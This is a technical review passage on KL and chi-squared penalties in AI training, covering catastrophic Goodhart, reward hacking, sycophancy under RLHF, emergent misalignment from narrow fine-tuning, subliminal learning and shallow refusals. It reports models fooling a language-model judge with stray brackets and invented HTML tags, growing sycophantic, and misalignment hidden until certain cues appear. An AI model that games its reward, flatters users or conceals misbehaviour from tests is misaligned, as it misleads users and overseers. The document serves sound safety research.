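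### When reward errors are heavy-tailed

Kwa and colleagues treat the reward as usefulness plus an error, and ask when a KL penalty can ensure that optimising the sum improves usefulness. This depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference model, for any t above 1. A reward above 10,000 then has a probability of 1 in 100 million. Raising this to 1 in 1,000, while leaving the relative probabilities within each group unchanged, gives a reverse KL of

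0.001 · ln(0.001/0.00000001) + 0.999 · ln(0.999/0.99999999) = 0.0115 − 0.0010 = 0.0105 nats.

The selected answers add at least 10 to the mean reward, because each is worth more than 10,000 and they make up a thousandth of the total. With this particular tail they add about 20, since the average reward above any threshold is twice the threshold. Moving to a higher threshold makes the same gain much cheaper:

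| | Rewards above 10,000 | Rewards above 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference model | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a trillion |
| Probability under the tuned model | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Increase in mean reward | about 20 | about 20 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0.0105 | 0.00015 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 100 | 100 |

If reward errors cause these huge scores, the tuned model is no more useful than before. It gives almost all the same answers as the reference model, plus a very rare one whose reward is far too high. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The limit on how common a rare output can become does not prevent it, because the overrated answer can stay rare. A larger β does not prevent it either, because the KL divergence can be made arbitrarily small without reducing the gain in average reward. In the formula for the optimum, the total Z is infinite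 at every β, so there is no best tuned model.

The same trick fails when the reward is normally distributed, because a normal distribution has a light tail. If the standard deviation is 1, a divergence of 0.0105 nats can raise the mean reward by at most 0.14.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if usefulness and error are independent and light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can make the optimal model arbitrarily useful. For example, if both are normal with a variance of 1, the optimal model has a divergence of 1/β² nats and its average usefulness rises by 1/β. With β = 0.5, usefulness rises by 2 at a divergence of 4 nats. Usefulness keeps rising as β falls, without peaking and then declining.

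To find out which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2's 7B chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling would overrate. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the mean reward by less than 0.03, while adding the roughly 13 nats of divergence mentioned earlier. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible strings, and they measured the tail of the reward rather than of its errors. A light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that its errors are light-tailed too.

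Independence is the more doubtful assumption. If errors were light-tailed and independent of usefulness, the gold scores in the 2022 experiments should not have fallen. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that answers with the largest errors also tend to be bad, though they can't rule out heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models.

Even an unbiased reward can fail if its error is not independent of usefulness. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of usefulness, but only mediocre answers have any error. Selecting for higher and higher rewards then favors mediocre answers whose errors raise their reward, and average usefulness returns to its starting level.

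Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out the catastrophic case, and a reward of 1 or 0 does this automatically. But clipping can introduce errors. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for instance, and a trading system's clipped reward would penalize a huge loss no more than a loss that just reaches the limit.

### Penalising the situations a model reaches

Small changes to an agent's actions can add up to a bad outcome while barely increasing a penalty applied to each action. Laidlaw and colleagues test this in one of their simulators, where a policy gives insulin to people with diabetes. The proxy reward emphasises the cost of insulin, while the true reward measures health. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy on each action, but the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range.

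They propose penalising changes in the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, with later steps given less weight. They measure these changes with chi-squared divergence, which penalises very unusual situations more heavily than KL does. In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence stays at 100 while the KL shrinks towards zero.

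The method comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward across the situations and actions of the reference policy, and measure all gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ),

provided the tuned policy never does anything the reference policy could not do. With r = 0.6, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1.25, the true gain is at least 0.18. If the divergence rises to 2, the lower limit becomes −0.22, and the policy may be worse than the reference.

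The guarantee is harder to obtain with a weak proxy. A policy's proxy gain is at most √χ², and the limit is positive only if the gain exceeds √(1 − r²) times that maximum. This threshold is 80% of the maximum for r = 0.6 and 95% for r = 0.3.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with each kind of penalty at several strengths, using five random seeds, and reported the median true reward at the best strength. The pandemic simulator's proxy ignores the political cost of lockdowns. For the language model, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward. Higher numbers are better throughout, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

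| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | |
| Chi-squared on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | |
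| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the glucose simulator, however, penalties on actions left the policy only about as good as the reference, while penalties on situations allowed most of the possible improvement. The last column has gaps because the two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt. The only comparison there is between KL and chi-squared, and their difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation between KL runs (0.27). The advantage of penalising situations should matter more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, but these experiments did not include any.

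Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, identify two problems with this work. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which a developer would not have. They also estimated the divergence by training another network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, but that network received too few updates, so some policies still reached situations that the reference policy never visited. Training it more thoroughly made such visits much rarer in some of the simulators.

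Liu and colleagues propose training against the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This gives a tighter guarantee:

true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

In the example with r = 0.6 and a divergence of 1.25, the lower limit rises from 0.18 to 0.20. But both limits become positive under the same condition, so the new one does not guarantee improvement in any additional cases. In experiments, the new method did better than the earlier one on worst-case reward, which it optimizes, and was competitive on true reward. It still needs a value for r, which a developer can only estimate.

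### Changing the penalty in language models

The KL penalty looks more effective in newer experiments than it did in the 2022 study. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports tests on general instructions, with reward models trained on the preferences of GPT-4.1 Nano. GPT-4.1 Nano also judged the trained model's answers against a set of reference answers, and the win rate is how often the trained model's answers were better. The researchers tuned the strength of each method and stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training.

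| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Early stopping alone did not match the KL penalty here, although Gao and colleagues had found the two equivalent. The training algorithm may explain the difference. PPO limited each update in their 2022 runs, whereas these runs took one step per batch, so clipping had no effect.

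How useful the penalty was also depended on how easily the model could exploit the reward. In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen models on school mathematics and scored answers with either a fixed rule or a small language model that saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. The table gives true accuracy on test questions.

| Training | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
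|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the models learned to fool the language-model judge with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model almost stopped answering correctly. The KL penalty prevented most of that damage in the larger model. When a fixed rule checked the answers instead, the models had much less to exploit, and the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points. These results support developers' practice of dropping the penalty when a program can check the answer, but not extending that practice to cases where a language model does the checking.

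Gradient regularisation, which did best in both tables, penalises the size of the training gradient instead of the distance from a reference model. This steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward, where a small change to the weights changes the score sharply. The gradient-regularisation paper argues that such peaks are often errors, because similar answers should have similar quality. Training could still settle on a broad region of overrated answers. The supporting theory also assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model's actions are discrete tokens.

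*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a related argument against penalising distance. In a summarising task with Pythia 1B, stronger KL penalties kept the model closer to its reference but also limited what it could discover. The paper's method, SignCert-PO, suppresses updates where the reward model seems unreliable. At a moderate divergence, it reached a higher peak gold score than any KL strength tested. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also tries to leave the model more freedom, by replacing the token-level penalty with one based on the reward model's internal representations of whole answers.

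*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that a KL penalty also preserves the reference model's faults, which forces a trade-off between the total score and the rarity of bad outputs. Its experiments used a coefficient of 10 because coefficients of 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as no penalty.

Mixing in human preference data is another way to limit reward hacking. Haldar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests, using a learned reward model. Half of the loss in their hybrid method, f-HAL, comes from reinforcement learning and half from fixed examples of good and bad answers. With the chi-squared divergence version, attacks from one test set succeeded against the 7B model 15% of the time, compared with 67% after GRPO. The f-HAL model also scored higher on general ability, 47.9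 against 44.3.

Most of this gain seems to come from the preference data. Training on the fixed examples alone, with the same divergence, gave an attack success rate of 16% and a general score of 48.2. The evidence that GRPO was hacking the reward is also mixed. Haldar and colleagues report that the 1.5B GRPO model refused a harmless question about recycling, and they interpret this as a learned habit of refusing everything. But attacks on that model succeeded 98% of the time on one test set and about 97% on another, so it was not refusing everything. They kept the KL coefficient at 0.1 throughout, and a stronger penalty might have changed the result.

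### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. Training with a reward model can increase it because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the formula for the optimum to show when this happens. Agreement becomes more common if the average of exp(reward/β) is higher among the reference model's agreeing answers than among its correcting ones.

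This nearly amounts to comparing average rewards when the penalty is strong, but a few very high rewards can decide the outcome when it is weak. Suppose a user states a false belief and the reference model agrees 30% of the time. Every answer that corrects the user earns 0.5. Most agreeing answers earn 0, but one in twenty is charming enough to earn 4, so agreeing answers average only 0.2.

| | Probability of agreeing |
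|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% |
| Optimum, β = 10 | 29% |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 49% |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 96% |

The reward favours correction on average, so the model becomes slightly less sycophantic under a strong penalty, but it becomes more sycophantic under a weak one. A brief test with a strong penalty could therefore miss a problem that appears when the developer lowers β to get more improvement. If agreeing answers had the higher average reward, training would increase sycophancy even under a strong penalty, though only slightly.

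Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief to each. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions.

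They then applied best-of-n sampling with increasing n. Sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Increasing n moves the output distribution further from the reference model, so this is indirect evidence about the effect of weakening a KL penalty. They did not train models at different values of β. Their PPO-trained model was more sycophantic than the SFT version, but that comparison involves only one training run.

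Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward instead of the penalty. On prompts that contain a false belief, their method subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing answer, just enough to stop agreement from becoming more common. In the example with β = 1, that amount is 0.80 points. They prove that, of all models no more sycophantic than the reference, the resulting model is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would produce. They have not yet tested the method in training, and it needs a reliable detector of agreement, which the model might learn to fool. Even if the method worked perfectly, the model in the example would still agree with the false belief 30% of the time, because the correction only prevents an increase.

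## Misalignment that spreads from narrow fine-tuning

A divergence penalty is unusually well suited to preventing emergent misalignment, because fine-tuning introduces almost all of it. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' test questions until they fine-tuned it on insecure code. Keeping its answers to unrelated questions unchanged would have prevented the problem. It is harder to do this while still letting the model learn the behaviour in the training data. Companies that sell fine-tuning need both, since they want their customers to get the behaviour they asked for.

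*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* cites an explanation by Soligo and colleagues (2026) of why misalignment spreads from narrow training. A model needs smaller weight changes to become misaligned in general than to become misaligned on one topic only, and the general solution is also more stable. Plain training therefore tends to find the general solution. A penalty on changes in other behaviour raises the training loss of that solution.

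### A penalty on the harmful data

In that paper, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared several defences on Qwen2.5 chat models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on four sets of bad answers: the insecure code from Betley and colleagues, and subtly harmful advice on legal, medical and security questions. Each run made one pass over 5,400 examples. The tuned model then answered eight open-ended questions, each in three formats, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

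The researchers also tested the model on 30 held-out questions from the training topic. They counted bad answers to these questions as successful learning, because a defence that blocks this narrow behaviour might also block harmless behaviour that a customer wants.

Their KL penalty compared the tuned model with the original chat model at each token of the training answers. They wrote it as a reverse KL and set its strength to 0.1. The table gives the results for the 7B model.

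| Training data | Misaligned on general questions, no penalty | Misaligned on general questions, KL penalty | Bad answers on the training topic, no penalty | Bad answers on the training topic, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

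The original model gave misaligned answers to 0.1% of the general questions, so nearly all of the misalignment came from fine-tuning. The penalty prevented more than 90% of it on every dataset. It also reduced incoherent answers to the general questions from 18% to 1% on average. In the 32B model, the penalty reduced average misalignment from 30% to 3%. Each figure comes from a single run. For the legal data at this penalty strength, Kaczér and colleagues report both 2.2% and 3.0%, which gives some idea of the noise.

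The penalty also removed about half of the behaviour that the data were meant to teach. Averages over the four datasets show how this cost changes with the penalty strength:

| Penalty strength | Misaligned on general questions | Bad answers on the training topic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | under 0.1% | 4.5% |
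| 1 | under 0.1% | 2.3% |

At a strength of 1, the tuned model behaved almost like the original, which gave bad answers to 1.3% of the topic questions. On average, no setting on this list stops the spread without a substantial loss of learning. Insecure code was an exception. At a strength of 0.03, misalignment on general questions was only 0.5%, and the model still wrote bad code for 50% of the held-out tasks.

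### What the penalty kept the model from learning

To test harmless learning, Kaczér and colleagues invented a task that redefines the arithmetic operators. If + and × swap meanings, for example, (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8 instead of 10. Plain SFT reached 30% to 38% accuracy on three such redefinitions, about the same as with the ordinary operators. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% to 1%, the same as before training.

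Such a complete failure is surprising at a strength of 0.1. Suppose the training text always has the same token at some position, and the program averages both terms of the loss over tokens. The loss is then lowest when

odds of the token = exp( 1/(λq) ) × its odds under the reference model,

where q is the token's new probability. For λ = 0.1 the factor is at least 22,000, which is enough to raise a token from 0.1% to about 97%. Kaplan and colleagues' penalty was nominally ten times as strong, and their model still learned 93% of its new facts. Perhaps training ended long before the optimum, or perhaps the program weighted the two terms differently. Summing the KL over each answer while averaging the cross-entropy, for instance, would make the same 0.1 much stricter.

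The penalty did not hurt performance on a more realistic task, answering questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model got no answers exactly right. Plain SFT raised its score to 41.6%, and SFT with the penalty raised it to 44.6%. The answers in this task are passages from the supplied text, so the model may not have had to change its behavior as much as it did for the redefined operators.

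A small test of reinforcement learning gave results between these. A 3B model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with β = 0.1, but fell to 61% with β = 1. The test measured only how well the model learned, not whether it became misaligned.

### Other defences during training

Kaczér and colleagues compared the KL penalty with five main alternatives. The table gives averages over the four harmful datasets for the 7B model.

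| Defence | Misaligned on general questions | Incoherent on general questions | Bad answers on the training topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Penalty on internal activations | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random safety data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected safety data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

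A persona vector is a direction in the model's internal activations that separates answers written under an "evil" instruction from answers written under a helpful one. The defence adds this vector to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the model towards bad answers, the weights change less to fit the harmful data. The defence worked well in SFT but badly in reinforcement learning, where adding the vector at the strength used in the table lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 38%.

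Inoculation prompting applies the same idea through the system prompt. During training, the prompt tells the model that it is an evil, malicious assistant, and developers remove it when they use the model. This reduced misalignment from 30% to 4.5% in the 32B model, but worked much less well in the 7B model.

The last two defences mix good answers to harmless requests into the training data, equal to 5% of the original set. For the selected version, Kaczér and colleagues trained misaligned models on the other datasets and looked for good answers that these models found unusually hard to predict. The score for each answer is

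(misaligned models' average loss − aligned model's loss) / (aligned model's loss + ε),

where the loss is the average cross-entropy per token and ε is a small constant. An answer with a loss of 0.8 under the aligned model and 1.2 under the misaligned ones scores about 0.5. The researchers also removed refusals, because many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals and training on them made the model less coherent.

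They rate selected safety data as the best defence because it stopped nearly all of the spread without harming performance on the narrow task. That ranking depends on how much the developer values the narrow task. A company that would be glad to lose the harmful behaviour on the training topic too might prefer the KL penalty, which also gave the fewest incoherent answers. Selected data had less of an advantage in the 32B model. With 5% added data, 4.5% of answers were still misaligned, compared with 2.8% under the KL penalty, and getting below 1% took four times as much added data.

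### Measuring the divergence on separate prompts

Usama and Qadir got better results on ordinary updates by measuring KL divergence on separate prompts. Other researchers tried this when fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, computing the KL penalty on about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The penalty balanced learning the medical behaviour with staying aligned elsewhere better than more elaborate methods did.

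It also worked better than adding the same examples to the training data. With a normal weight, the added examples did not prevent misalignment, and with a weight high enough to prevent it, the model learned the task less well.

Training on a text with cross-entropy has a different effect from using the same text for a KL penalty. Suppose an example continues with "see" where the reference model gives "see" 40%, "call" 35% and "ask" 25%. Cross-entropy is lowest when "see" has 100%, so training on the example moves the model away from its reference. KL is lowest when all three probabilities stay the same. With cross-entropy, a model can also memorise 300 answers and still behave badly on other prompts, whereas the KL term continues to penalise any change in the alternatives' probabilities at every position.

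The quality of the answers also matters less under the penalty. The 300 examples came from a dataset of human preferences, and some of the preferred answers were good only compared with the rejected ones. Training on a poor answer teaches the model to imitate it, but a KL penalty uses the answer only as text on which to compare the two models' predictions.

The difference should shrink if the reference model had written the examples, because training on a model's own samples is a noisier version of the forward KL penalty. Kaczér and colleagues replaced the dataset's answers with the reference model's own, though without a matching KL run. In the 32B model, this reduced incoherence from 7.4% to 1.8% but left misalignment at about 5%, so the source of the answers doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

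### Which prompts offer protection

A divergence penalty on one prompt discourages weight changes that alter the model's answer to that prompt. It doesn't discourage changes that affect only the model's answers to other prompts, so a penalty on prompts unlike those where the failure appears should protect less against it.

An experiment on sycophancy had a similar result. A small Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors from conversations in which the user's proposed answer was always correct. Afterwards, it also confirmed users' wrong answers, both in mathematics and in other subjects. Examples in which the assistant corrected a user about greatest common divisors stopped the model from confirming wrong answers to those problems, but examples of corrections about capital cities did not.

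In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested how far misalignment spreads across topics and tasks. They combined each of three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with each of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) to make twelve sets of prompts. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad answers from one set at a time and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment spread more easily between topics than between tasks. Advice and tutoring were the most closely linked tasks, possibly because both involve telling the user what to do.

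When a model is fine-tuned on bad medical advice, a divergence penalty applied on requests for financial advice may protect against misalignment better than one applied on requests to summarise medical articles. This is a prediction, since Askin and colleagues did not test penalties.

Their results on repair complicate this. When they retrained a misaligned model on good answers, almost any of the twelve sets brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. Preventing the spread may therefore require more closely matched prompts than reversing it does, possibly because these models had already had extensive safety training, which could make aligned behavior easier to restore than to remove.

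### When the reference model is misaligned

Askin and colleagues also tested what amounts to a KL penalty with the wrong reference model. They fine-tuned a model on bad answers to make a misaligned teacher, then trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, to match the teacher's probabilities on harmless prompts. For the two methods that used the teacher's answers, they first removed any that were openly misaligned. The spread of a trait through such harmless-looking text is called subliminal learning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the student gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before training, while the teacher gave them 83% of the time.

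| Training | Misaligned after training on general prompts | Misaligned after training on maths prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 58% | 26% |
| Reverse KL on the student's own answers | 67% | 25% |
| Forward KL on the teacher's answers | 72% | about 30% |

Matching the teacher's probabilities on general prompts passed on more misalignment than copying its answers did, even when the student wrote all the text itself. With an aligned teacher, the same three methods returned misaligned students to nearly the original model's rate of misalignment. A KL term can therefore remove a fault or spread one, depending on which model it pulls the student towards.

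The maths column shows that maths examples passed on far less of the teacher's behaviour than general ones, even though there were more than six times as many of them. If maths prompts are ineffective at spreading misalignment, they are probably also a poor choice for applying a penalty against it.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a KL penalty to block this kind of transfer. The penalty's strength decays during training, to suppress the unwanted trait while still letting the model learn the task.

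### Training after the penalty ends

A decaying penalty could be a risky defence against emergent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues report that, in work by Soligo and colleagues, a KL penalty suppresses the spread, but misalignment becomes general again after very little training without it. This fits the explanation that the general solution is easier to reach and more stable than the narrow one. The penalty keeps the model at a narrow solution, while the training data still favour the general one. A company that offers fine-tuning would need to keep the penalty on in every later run, which it could not enforce if it had released the model's weights.

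*BLOCK-EM*, a method that penalises internal features instead of outputs, has a related weakness. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. For one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it gave about 131,000. They looked for features that changed most when the model became misaligned, then tested each candidate by turning it up in the original model and down in the misaligned one. They kept 20 features that could both cause and reduce misalignment. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

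λ · max(0, activation − reference activation)²,

and the formula is reversed for features that fall. Changes in the harmless direction cost nothing, nor do changes in any other feature.

With features found on bad financial advice, the method reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average over six kinds of training data. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the model's success at the narrow task fell by a relative 4%. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tried a KL penalty, at strengths from 0.01 to 1. For the same reduction in misalignment, it lowered success at the narrow task more than their method did. That agrees with Kaczér and colleagues' 7B results, where a reduction of about 92% came with the loss of nearly half of the narrow behaviour. Neither comparison includes a KL penalty on separate prompts, which would probably have preserved more of the narrow behaviour.

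*BLOCK-EM* also needs more information than a KL penalty, which needs only the original model. A developer has to train a misaligned model first and have prompts that reveal the fault in order to find the features, so *BLOCK-EM* guards against a fault that somebody has already seen.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned even with the penalty still applied. Freezing all the layers above the penalised one did not prevent this. They then searched the misaligned model again and found new features in the same layer. Blocking both sets of features kept misalignment lower, which suggests that the model had learned to produce the same behaviour through different features. A KL penalty constrains behaviour whichever features produce it, because it compares output probabilities, but it does so only on the text it covers, so the model could still use such features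 on other prompts.

### Protecting the first words of a refusal

Researchers have also used a divergence constraint to address a separate problem, which is that models can stop refusing harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their base models on harmful answers and found that most of the KL divergence was in the first few tokens, where a refusal would begin. If so, a developer can protect refusals by constraining those tokens and leaving the rest of the answer fairly free.

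Their loss for each token is

−(2/βₜ) · ln σ( βₜ · ln ρ ),

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and βₜ depends on the token's position. The gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by 2/(1 + ρ^βₜ). At the start, ρ is 1 and the factor is 1, so training begins as usual. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. Once a token has become ten times as likely as under the reference model, the factor is 0.02 at the second position and 0.89 at the tenth. Learning therefore slows almost to a stop in the opening words and continues nearly unchanged in the rest.

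One study fine-tuned Llama 2's 7B chat model on three harmless datasets and measured how often it then gave harmful answers to harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 1.5%.

| Training data | Harmful answers, plain SFT | Harmful answers, constrained SFT | Task score, plain SFT | Task score, constrained SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of dialogues | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
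| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The constraint preserved most refusals and, except in mathematics, only slightly reduced the gains from fine-tuning. In mathematics, the model lost about a quarter of its gain, though there was little damage to prevent. A Gemma model lost hardly any refusals under plain SFT, so it provides little evidence either way.

The idea probably does not extend to emergent misalignment, because bad advice in reply to an innocent question can open with the same words as good advice and become harmful several sentences later.

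*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) chooses which tokens to protect by their identity rather than their position. It compares a chat model with its base model on harmful questions and selects the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most.

### False answers as a symptom

Narrow fine-tuning on bad answers can also make a model hallucinate about unrelated subjects. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code and several kinds of bad advice. They measured eight behaviours before and after fine-tuning, using 3,202 test items, and left out items on the same subject as the training data. To measure hallucination, they used two language models to check each answer against a known correct one, and did not count refusals.

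They report each change as a share of the room for it to get worse:

shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate).

A model whose hallucination rate rises from 20% to 44% has a shift of 0.30. The table gives averages over the datasets and the change in the model's score on three tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

| Model | Shift in hallucination | Average shift, all behaviours | Change in capability (points) |
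|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.73 | 0.57 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.41 | 0.31 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.32 | 0.24 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.27 | 0.22 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.26 | 0.20 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.20 | 0.22 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.00 | 0.08 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.2 |

Hallucination rose clearly in six of the eight models. In Ministral and the smallest Gemma, some of the rise may come from lost knowledge, since their capability scores also fell. That explanation is weaker for the two Qwen3 models and Gemma-3-12B, whose capability scores rose slightly. The result for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect its unusual architecture, because the fine-tuning method left a large part of the network untouched.

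For twelve of the thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers. The average shift across behaviours was close to zero, so the content of the bad answers caused the damage, rather than fine-tuning on those subjects. This differs from the hallucinations that Kaplan and colleagues studied, which came from learning new facts about names that resembled familiar ones. However, each combination of model and dataset had only one training run. Fine-tuning also made all eight models less coherent, some of them much less. The rates exclude incoherent answers, so for those models they are based on fewer and possibly unrepresentative answers.

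Domingues and colleagues tested no defences, so it is still unknown whether a KL penalty would also prevent these false answers. In their comparison, scores on the eight questions that Kaczér and colleagues used accounted for 77% of the variation in hallucination shifts but only 28% of the variation in deception. A penalty that keeps a model's answers to those questions aligned is therefore likely to limit hallucination too, but deception could rise unnoticed. Fine-tuning on insecure code, for example, produced an average score of zero on the eight questions in these models but still caused a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Domingues and colleagues also cite evidence that some defences only hide emergent misalignment, so that the model passes standard tests but misbehaves when the prompt contains certain cues.
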